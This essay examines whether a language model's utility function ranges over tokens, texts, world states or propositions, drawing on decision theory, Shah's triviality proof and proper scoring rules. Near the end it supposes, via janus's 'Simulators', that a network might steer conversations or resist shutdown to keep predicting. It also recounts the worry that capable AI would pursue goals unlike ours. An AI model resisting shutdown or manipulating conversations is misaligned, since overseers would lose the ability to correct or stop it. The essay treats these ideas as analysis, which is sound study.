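# What a Language Model's Utility Function Would Range Over: Tokens, Texts, World States or Propositions

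## Language models, utility functions and the four candidate domains

A utility function assigns numbers to things, with higher numbers for the things an agent prefers more. Economists and philosophers have long used such functions to describe how people choose. Researchers now fit them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report what the models seem to value.

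A language model produces text, but the preferences that people ascribe to it mostly concern other things, such as who gets a medicine. Anyone who says that a language model maximises utility therefore has to specify the utility function's domain, which is the set of things it assigns numbers to. There are four candidates: the next token (a small unit of text), the whole text, states of the world outside the text, and propositions. Propositions, which can be true or false, are the objects of desire in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The same behaviour can look like perfect utility maximisation over one domain and look inconsistent over another.

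### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as a string of tokens, each of them a word, a part of a word or a sign. The text so far is its context. From the context the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

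p(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σ exp(z(v)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and τ is a positive number, the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between logits count: adding five to all of them changes nothing. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for":

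| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It adds the token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The four tokens rank in the same order in every column, but with sampling at a temperature of 0.1 the program almost always writes "all", while at 10 it picks each of the four about equally often. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, so how decisive the model appears depends partly on a setting outside the network.

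Training determines the logits, starting with pretraining. The network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and its loss at each position is −log p(w), where w is the token that actually came next. In the τ = 1 column above, the loss would be 0.82 if the next token were "all" and 2.53 if it were "that". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the average loss.

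Developers then post-train the network, first on sample instructions with good responses, using the same loss, and then on pairs of responses where people have marked the better one. A newer method rewards answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, get a lot of this training and still a good deal of training on human feedback. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats text generation as a chain of decisions in which the state is the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a reward scores the output.

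We cannot infer a language model's utility function from its training objective alone. In a forum thread titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant wrote, "It wants to find the best next token", where the best is the likeliest. Others replied that this describes the training signal, which is different from a utility function. Nobody updates the weights once the model is in use, so its score on the objective can no longer affect what it does. The reply is right about the pretraining loss, which can't be computed in a live conversation because there is no known next token. A model may still behave as though it maximised something, but the training code does not settle whether it does.

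### Preference, utility and representation theorems

Decision theory starts from preferences between options. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, there is a utility function that gives the higher number to the preferred option. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300.

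Gambles are needed to measure how much more the agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility depends on the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, which here is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

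John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem that shows when that assumption holds. An agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function on the prizes exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means roughly that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Independence means that a part shared by two lotteries does not affect their ranking. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Leonard Savage, and later Bolker for Jeffrey's theory, proved theorems that derive both a probability function and a utility function from preferences. None of these results implies that anything inside the agent calculates the utilities or probabilities.

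People sometimes violate these conditions. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function on sums of money fits both. A suitable function does exist if winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a separate outcome, worse than merely winning nothing. This repair changes only the function's domain and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is available for any violation of the theory.

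### Trivial, testable and informative attributions

To say that a system maximises utility is to claim that it maximises a utility function on some domain. The claim is trivial if, whatever the system does, some utility function on that domain fits its behaviour. It is testable if some possible behaviour would contradict it, and informative if it predicts behaviour that was not used to fit the utility function.

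Suppose a traveller makes strict choices between pairs of cities, taking Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. No utility function on the three cities fits this cycle, so attributing one to the traveller is a testable claim. A function fitted to only the first two choices is informative, because it predicts that the traveller will take Cardiff over Amsterdam. Once a function has been fitted to choices between all three pairs, it has nothing left to predict about these cities. If the domain instead consists of entries like "Amsterdam, when the alternative was Cardiff", every pattern of choices fits some utility function, even a cycle, and the attribution becomes trivial. A particular function on that domain can still be wrong about a later choice, but another function will always fit all the choices, including that one. For some domains, a short proof shows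 that every possible behaviour fits some function.

### A summary of choices or a description of desires

Even an informative utility function can be interpreted in two ways. On the revealed-preference view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choice behaviour and the function summarises it. Preferences are then automatically complete wherever the agent has to choose, as a model does when its instructions allow only two replies. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so a forced answer need not reflect any preference.

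The literature on language models is similarly divided. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. For an interpretationist, an informative, simple and coherent attribution is nearly enough to establish that a system has a desire. Representationalists also require an internal state that has the right content and plays the role of a desire. Accordingly, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*.

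Some evidence now comes from a model's internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. Preferences inferred from a model's choices between described options are called elicited preferences. The researchers then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that predicted these utilities. For tasks held out of the fit, the predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.87. When they added this direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the chance that the model chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

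So something in that network tracks the fitted utilities and can influence the choice, which is more than the summary reading requires. But this doesn't settle the domain, because a language model completes a task mostly by writing a text, and the utilities could attach to the completed task or to the kind of text that completes it.

### The clinic example

An example makes the four domains easier to compare. A language model receives a message about one spare vaccine dose. It must reply "A" to send the dose to the north clinic or "B" to send it to the south clinic, and it replies "A".

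If the domain is the next token, the utilities belong to "A" and "B" as continuations of that message. If the domain is the whole text, they belong to the prompt together with the complete response, which is called a trajectory in reinforcement learning. Here the two trajectories are the message followed by "A" and the message followed by "B". The two domains are nearly the same when the reply is one token long. They differ in longer responses, where a token that scores poorly by itself may lead to a better text overall.

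World states are complete descriptions of how things are outside the text, in every respect the agent cares about. In one, the dose reaches the north clinic and an elderly patient gets it; in another, the van breaks down and the dose spoils. Neither reply determines a single state, so the model would need a probability for each state given each reply, and "A" is the better reply if its expected utility is higher than the other reply's.

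A proposition is usually a less complete description than a world state. The proposition that the north clinic receives the dose is true in many possible worlds, some where the van is late and some where it is early, and one can model it as the set of all those worlds. Jeffrey calls a proposition's utility its desirability, which is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence (the probability it assigns) in each. It is also a proposition that the model replies "A", so a utility function over propositions can represent both a liking for the letter and a liking for the clinic.

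It takes more than one reply to distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for where the dose goes. At least in clear cases, we can distinguish them by asking again with the labels swapped, so that "A" sends the dose south and "B" sends it north.

| Reply, original labels | Reply, swapped labels | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A liking for "A" |
| B | B | A liking for "B" |
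| A | B | A liking for the north clinic |
| B | A | A liking for the south clinic |

The swap doesn't separate every explanation. If "A" always comes first in the prompt, a preference for the first option can't be distinguished from a preference for "A". Gilg and colleagues dealt with position by randomising which task came first. A model that picks the north clinic both before and after the swap might also be responding to the word "north", which an experimenter could check by renaming the clinics. Because the two prompts are different texts, a utility function on whole texts can fit any row of the table.

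Sampling makes the results less tidy. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model replies "A" 90% of the time with the original labels and 30% of the time with the swapped ones, and otherwise replies "B". By the softmax formula, the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, with the original labels and ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, with the swapped ones. If a preference for "A" and a preference for the north clinic simply add up, the first gap is the letter's contribution plus the clinic's, and the second is the letter's minus the clinic's. This gives about 0.7 for the letter and 1.5 for the clinic. But some pair of numbers would fit any two percentages strictly between 0 and 100, so the fit alone doesn't support attributing these preferences to the model. Asking the question again with "1" and "2"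 as labels, in both arrangements, would test the attribution. If it is right, the clinic's contribution should again be about 1.5.

### Network, assistant and character

"The model" in such an example can mean at least three things, any of which might have the utility function. The trained network is the function from contexts to next-token distributions that the weights define. The assistant is the helpful character that a chatbot presents by default, and much of its manner comes from post-training. The network can also write many other characters, such as a villain in a story or a politician giving a speech. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, consider it sensible to speak of the goals of the assistant or of a person in a story, but riskier to attribute goals to the network that writes them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of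 artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters really have beliefs and desires, which arise between user and model during a conversation. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting character as an illusion. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-desires" to a further candidate, a virtual entity bound to the thread of one conversation. The choice among these candidates affects the fitted utilities. When Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma-3-27B to play an evil persona, the utilities they fitted to its choices had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. In the clinic example, a utility function fitted to the assistant's replies could therefore be wrong about the villain's, even though the same network wrote both.

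## Why some domains let any behaviour count as maximising utility

### Shah's construction

On some domains, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, gave the best-known proof while answering an argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from money pumps, which are series of trades that take money from anyone with cyclic preferences. In the standard version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. The traveller will swap an Amsterdam ticket for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay to get the Amsterdam ticket back, ending up with the original ticket and less money.

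According to coherence arguments, losses like this show that an agent does best to maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs how this led people to worry about AI. They reasoned that a highly capable system will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue goals very competently, which is dangerous if its goals differ from ours. Shah denied that maximising utility implies pursuing goals.

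1. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far.
2. Take any policy, and let U(h, a) be 1 if it takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.
3. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. An agent that departs from it gets 0 at that step, so no other policy has a higher total.
4. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function on pairs of a history and an action.
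5. Some policies pursue no goal in the ordinary sense. A robot might only twitch, or always take whichever option has the label "A".
6. So a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing any goal.

Step 3 needs a change if the agent can affect how long it goes on acting, as a language model does when it writes its end marker. Suppose the policy writes two words and then the end marker, getting 1 for each, for a total of 3. Another policy writes a third word instead of the end marker and gets 0 for it, but may then get 1 for each of the next ten tokens, for a total of 12. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure as well fixes this, because the second policy's total is then only 2.

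AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a shorter version of the argument that requires only observed behaviour. Whatever the agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

Policies that choose at random need a different function, for instance one that gives 1 to every action the policy might take. For a language model with ordinary sampling this has an odd result. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so the function is 1 everywhere. (Fitting the probabilities themselves takes a looser idea of maximising, in which the model chooses noisily.)

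A constant function like this is enough to make the claim trivial, because if everything has the same utility, no policy can do better than any other, and all of them maximise it. Shah's construction needs a new function for each policy, whereas a single constant function fits every policy on every domain, including the three cities. Savage ruled it out with an axiom that the agent must strictly prefer some option to another. But an observer who sees only a choice can't tell whether the agent preferred that option or was indifferent. The payment in the money pump helps, because a traveller who values money and pays to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam is not indifferent between them.

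### Why histories leave no room for a cycle

No utility function fits the cycle of three cities because each city appears in two of the three choices. This changes if the objects of choice include their histories. The Amsterdam that the traveller gives up at the start is then "Amsterdam, before any swaps", and the one they buy back is "Amsterdam, after visiting the ticket office twice". The three choices now involve six objects, and each appears once. Giving 1 to whatever the traveller took and 0 to whatever they turned down fits all three choices, and the same rule would have fitted the opposite choices. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline boasts of having pumped them for money, but the passenger wanted a trip to Paris, which is a history.

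Within one run, a history can never recur, because each one is longer than the one before. A language model is unusual in that an experimenter can run it again from exactly the same text. A cycle is still impossible on Shah's domain, because the rerun only repeats the same choice between the same alternatives. A cycle would require the same option to appear in choices against different alternatives.

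### The individuation of outcomes

Philosophers had already encountered this problem as the individuation of outcomes, the question of when two outcomes count as the same. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.

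Maurice can defend his choices by treating staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative. Staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, and home (instead of mountaineering). Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit everything he does.

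This kind of redescription is sometimes plainly right. Mamou takes another case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and the host gets the other one. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. The guest cares partly about whether the host ends up with the worse apple. We can check that explanation by seeing whether the guest takes the big apple when alone at a market stall. We could check Maurice's explanation in a similar way, by offering him a choice that nobody else will ever hear about. A redescription makes predictions about other situations if it names a feature found in them, but not if it only records what else was on offer.

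Broome worried that if people may always split outcomes in this way, transitivity rules out no combination of preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he used this point against moderate Humeans. A Humean, in his sense, thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including intransitive ones. Broome argued that the moderate cannot forbid any combination, since every combination becomes transitive once outcomes are divided finely enough. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticises redescribing outcomes to protect the requirements of decision theory from counterexamples.

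Broome proposed two ways to limit which differences between outcomes may count. The first treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If looking cowardly is no reason to care, staying home is a single outcome for Maurice, and his preferences form a cycle after all. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. His two versions of home must then have equal utilities, which is impossible because his choices put one above Rome and the other below mountaineering, which he ranks below Rome. Either limit gives transitivity some content again, but both depend on a judgement about what it is rational to care about, and a Humean can't make that judgement.

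Other philosophers have used the agent's own attitudes to set the limit. James Dreier, whose *Rational preference* (1996) examines how to interpret decision theory's technical terms, would ask Maurice whether he really cares about how mountaineering relates to the alternative of staying at home. If he does, he should prefer home (instead of Rome) to mountaineering. That is a strange preference to ask about because nobody could offer him the choice, since if mountaineering is on offer, home is no longer "home, when the alternative was Rome".

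Mamou objects with a variant, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make sense, but she distinguishes two versions of Rome, so she need not prefer home (instead of Rome) to mountaineering and can fail Dreier's test. One could run the test on every option, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three options, each with two possible alternatives, make six finely described outcomes and 15 pairs of them, and only three of those pairs could ever be real choices. The agent would have to report its preferences over the other 12. If the agent is a language model, its report is another text it has produced, and a utility function over texts can fit that text like any other.

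Philip Pettit took the problem to show that decision theory is incomplete on its own. The theory starts from attitudes to outcomes but doesn't settle which outcomes are the same. Pettit would settle that by drawing on our everyday practice of explaining people by the properties they want things to have. Mamou agrees that something is missing but isn't convinced that everyday psychology can supply it. On Mamou's view, standard theory presupposes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory should explain where good descriptions come from. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a framework that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the properties behind a preference into those of the option itself, those that relate the option to its context, and those of the context alone. The framework makes it possible to state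 explicitly which of these properties may count.

Broome wanted a standard of rationality, so he needed a general rule. Someone who only wants to describe a system has an easier task. They need only choose the domain before looking at the behaviour, and accept the result if no utility function fits. When Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks they offered to Gemma-3-27B, they treated a task as the same option whether it was listed first or second. They didn't have to show that caring about the order would be irrational. If the order affected the model's choices, their utilities would predict those choices less well, and they could detect this.

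### How much a domain excludes

We can count how much behaviour a domain excludes. Suppose a system makes a strict choice from every pair of n options. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and two ways to choose in each, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice. A utility function fits a pattern exactly when the pattern ranks the options from best to worst, and there are n! such rankings (n × (n−1) × … × 1).

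| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three options, the claim that a system maximises utility rules out very little. It excludes only the two cycles, one in each direction, so a system that tossed a coin for every pair would pass three times in four. With ten options, the same claim is very demanding. But if the domain divides options so finely that none recurs, every pattern of choices fits some utility function, however many choices the system makes. The 45 choices between ten options then involve 90 different objects, and all 35 trillion possible patterns pass.

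The choice of questions also matters. If an experimenter asks only about A and B, B and C, and C and D, some utility function fits every possible pattern of answers, even though B and C each appear twice, because the comparisons never form a loop. Adding a question about D and A closes the loop, and a utility function then fits 14 of the 16 patterns. Studies that sample a small part of the possible pairs can therefore be much less demanding tests than the number of options suggests. All these shares assume that the choices are strict. If any choice might be between equally valued options, the constant utility function again fits every pattern.

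The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that takes this into account. It is the hit rate minus the share of behaviours that the theory allows:

m = r − a,

where r is the proportion of cases that the theory gets right and a is the proportion of all possible behaviours that would have counted as right. Say that 80 of 100 systems choose without a cycle. If they chose between five options, the score is 0.80 − 0.117, or about 0.68. With three options it is 0.80 − 0.75, which is only 0.05, and if just 70 of the systems had passed, it would be −0.05, worse than the theory would do on coin tosses. For utility over histories the hit rate is always 100% and so is the share allowed, so the score is zero whatever the systems do.

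Under Selten's measure, one stray choice among 45 can create a cycle and make the whole system count as a miss. A less strict statistic, which researchers have measured in language models, is the proportion of triples of options that form a cycle. It averages 25% when choices are made by coin toss. But a system that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet has no cycles, so it would get close to a perfect score on Selten's measure with ten options. A theory scores well on that measure by ruling things out and being right, which can't show that the system cares about the things the names stand for.

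### Simplicity, counterfactual choices and limits on history

Ronny Fernandez, who writes about AI alignment, accepted Shah's proof but argued that what matters is whether a system is modelled well as a utility maximiser, since any system can be modelled as one. The twitching robot's behaviour can be predicted by a program that just prints "twitch" over and over. It can also be predicted by a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement with the highest utility, where the consequences of twitching have utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing more. For a chess program, however, the description "it makes moves that help it win" is short and can be used to predict moves in games that nobody has played yet.

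Recording a choice for each of the 45 pairs among ten options takes 45 bits. If the choices contain no cycle, they all follow from a ranking of the options, so a utility function can describe them in about 22 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. If every choice is between new objects, no choice follows from the others, and the utility function needs the full 45 bits. Shah's function is an extreme case because writing it down requires already knowing what the policy does after every history.

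I think this reply's central point about compression is correct, but it replaces the original claim with a stronger one.

The claim changes from "some utility function fits this system" to "a utility function is the shortest good account of this system", which can be false and is false for the robot. But Shah pointed out that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, so a system may seem to have goals because the observer doesn't understand it. Comparing the shortest programs avoids this problem, and switching programming languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, but no general method can find the shortest program. A simple utility function is also not enough, since a preference for the label "A" is very simple but "it always picks A" is simpler.

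Another reply appeals to a system's full counterfactual behaviour, which includes what it would do in situations that never arise. This doesn't answer Shah's construction on its own domain, because a policy already specifies what the system would do after every history. It does help on coarser domains. A person has to make three choices one after another, so a change in time or experience might explain a cycle. But an experimenter can give three copies of a language model the same preceding text and offer each a different pair from the same three cities. If their choices form a cycle, no difference in their pasts can explain it. The only remaining way to reconcile the cycle with maximising utility is to say, as Maurice does, that an option changes with the alternative, and whoever chooses the domain can exclude that in advance.

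A third approach is to limit how utility may depend on history. Suppose that each city has a fixed value per day, and that total utility is the sum of these values minus the fares. A traveller who pays to move every day, from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff and back to Amsterdam, gets the three cities' values every three days and pays three fares. Staying in the best city gives at least as much value and requires at most one fare. So over a long enough period, endless circling doesn't maximise any utility function of this form, as long as money counts for something. But if the daily values may vary with the date, circling can maximise a function that favours each city on the days the traveller is there.

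The mathematics doesn't require such a limit, but training might give us a reason to accept it. If developers reward a system only for its final results, a policy that wastes effort going in circles will tend to score worse, and training will select against it. But this is an empirical argument about how developers train systems, and the limit can also exclude reasonable preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an outcome's description can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about. An agent that refuses to lie even when the final results would be the same cares about part of the history. And if the description of a "state" is detailed enough to include old tickets and memories, it includes most of the history anyway.

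### Whether incoherence has a cost

Grace defends coherence arguments by looking at what produces behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, and the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their conflict and drive off. Similarly, a system whose behaviour fits some utility function might have conflicting internal preferences, and that conflict may push it to change.

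Grace's example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. Some utility function fits this behaviour, perhaps one that ranks this exact sequence of choices highest. But if the assistant wants good memberships and wants to save money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to reform it. More coherent competitors may also displace it. Grace expects reform to leave such a system close to where it started but less wasteful, and so more effective at pursuing goals. Reform is unlikely to make it care only about performing a particular series of movements.

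Shah's proof doesn't contradict this claim about probabilities, because the proof concerns only what is logically possible. How much the claim supports is harder to judge. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is and notes that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after a very long period of evolution. The argument also depends on preferences that one can identify separately from behaviour. Identifying them in a language model would take evidence like the internal direction that Gilg and colleagues found, but a single direction that tracks utilities is far from enough to show that two preferences conflict.

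The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in coherence arguments. People often cite theorems as proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better by the agent's own standards. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey don't show that an agent who violates their axioms will lose anything.

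Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers a trip to Cardiff to the same trip with a dollar less to spend, and has no preference between Bangkok and either of them. This traveller can accept swapping Cardiff for Bangkok, and then Bangkok for the poorer trip to Cardiff, but the two swaps together lose a dollar. Thornley's remedy is never to take an option that is worse than one already turned down. A traveller who follows this rule keeps Bangkok, loses nothing, and never has to act against a preference. One can object that the better trip to Cardiff is gone by the time of the second swap, and it is unclear why an unavailable option should matter. That may be a good objection to the rule as a standard of rationality, but it is a weaker objection to the rule as a prediction about AI systems, which could follow it whether or not they ought to.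 Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, already allow gaps in preferences like this traveller's, provided that one could fill them in consistently.

Whether Thornley is right about behaviour also depends on the domain. On Shah's domain, every policy maximises some utility function, so the statement Thornley denies applies to no policy and is vacuously true. On a domain of cities and dollars, the statement is a substantive claim about what agents must do to avoid losses, and Thornley's traveller is a reason to doubt it.

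## Utility over next tokens

Two claims connect utility with next tokens. The first is that pretraining scores the network by the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The second is that the finished network prefers some tokens to others, as it might prefer "A" to "B" in the clinic example. The first claim is true, but the utility it describes does not range over tokens.

### What the log score values

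The log score, log p(w), is the negative of the pretraining loss, where p(w) is the probability the model gave to the token w that followed. It falls without limit as p(w) approaches zero. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes such a score as the "reward or utility" of predicting a distribution when a particular outcome occurs. In the terms of *Informational Substitutes* (2017), this is a decision problem in which the options are probability distributions. The utility function therefore ranges over pairs of a predicted distribution and the token that followed.

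Suppose a certain context in the training texts continues with "all" 60% of the time and with "the" 40% of the time. The table gives the expected log score, using natural logarithms, and the expected Brier score of four predictions. The Brier score is an alternative to the log score that equals 2p(w) − Σ p(v)² when the next token is w.

| Predicted chance of "all" | Predicted chance of "the" | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
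|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.984 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | −∞ | 0.20 |

The true frequencies do best on both scores. A score is strictly proper if this holds whatever the true frequencies are. The log score is strictly proper because, if q is the true distribution and p is some prediction, predicting q scores higher than predicting p by an average of Σ q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)). Since log x is never more than x − 1, this sum is at least zero, and it is zero only when p equals q. Under the log score, a network therefore gains nothing by putting all its probability on the most likely token, which is the worst of the four predictions in the table.

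*Heckerthoughts* (2023) notes that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. But other strictly proper scores have the same optimum. A network that predicted perfectly would maximise both the expected log score and the expected Brier score, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which one its developers had used. The choice does matter for imperfect networks. Shao and colleagues found that fine-tuning two LLaMA models with other strictly proper scores instead of the log score could substantially improve their translations and summaries.

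### Always choosing the likeliest token

A different utility function does favour the most likely token. Suppose a system gets 1 for writing the token that actually comes next and 0 for any other. In the example, always writing "all" scores 0.6 on average, while sampling according to the true frequencies scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

A course chapter, *The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* (2025), tries out this utility function on a small program that predicts each word of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights from the two words before it. The program wrote that everyone has the right to freedom of opinion and expression and that this right includes freedom to change one's religion or belief, then repeated these statements endlessly. Once a pair of words recurred, the most likely next word was the same as before, so the loop could not end. Sampling from the probabilities avoided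 the loop. The chapter calls it an open question which outcomes and utilities underlie a language model's choice of words.

Many large language models also get stuck like this, though they need not, since their context keeps growing and never exactly recurs. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

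Pipis and colleagues trace much of the looping to errors in learning, so it doesn't show that the smaller model likes repetition. Suppose that at some point in a proof the training texts continue with the right next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time, and that the network can't tell which of five possible steps is right. Its best prediction gives each step a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Restating is now the most likely continuation, although the training texts usually move on. This prediction has the highest expected log score available to a network that can't distinguish the steps, but greedy decoding turns it into a loop. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid such loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Raising the temperature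 doesn't correct the underlying errors, and OpenThinker3 still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B at high temperatures.

The decoding rule also has an objective of its own. Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, treat decoding as the choice of a distribution q over tokens. If s(v) is the logit of token v, ordinary sampling picks the q that maximises

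Σ q(v) s(v) + τ H(q),

where H(q) = −Σ q(v) log q(v) is the entropy, a measure of how widely q spreads its probability. At the maximum, s(v) − τ log q(v) has the same value for every token, which makes q(v) proportional to exp(s(v)/τ). That is the softmax formula. Without the entropy term, the best q puts everything on the top token, which is greedy decoding. The same logits thus fit two objectives, and whoever runs the model picks between them.

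The entropy term also conflicts with expected utility over tokens. If two tokens have equal logits, a coin toss between them scores higher on this objective than either token alone. The independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern requires indifference between the coin toss and either token.

### The argument in "Simulators"

One participant in the forum thread *Does a LLM have a utility function?* recommended "Simulators", an essay by janus. The essay grants that anything can trivially be modelled as maximising utility, but argues that a utility function is a bad description of a network trained only to predict text. The people who wrote the training texts had incompatible aims and often pursued them poorly. Many tokens, such as the year in a date, aren't steps towards anyone's goal. And when the context leaves the next token uncertain, the log score favours spreading probability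 across the possible tokens, whereas a utility maximiser has no reason to act more randomly just because it knows less.

janus proposes to think of the network as a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and to look for goals in the characters it simulates. A network can write a villain's plan and then the oversight that ruins it, and there is no need to say that it wanted either.

The essay also considers how a network that really valued accurate prediction might behave. It might steer conversations towards predictable text, or resist shutdown to keep predicting. Pretraining gives no reason to expect such behaviour. The network doesn't write the texts it learns from, so favouring one token could not have made later ones easier to predict.

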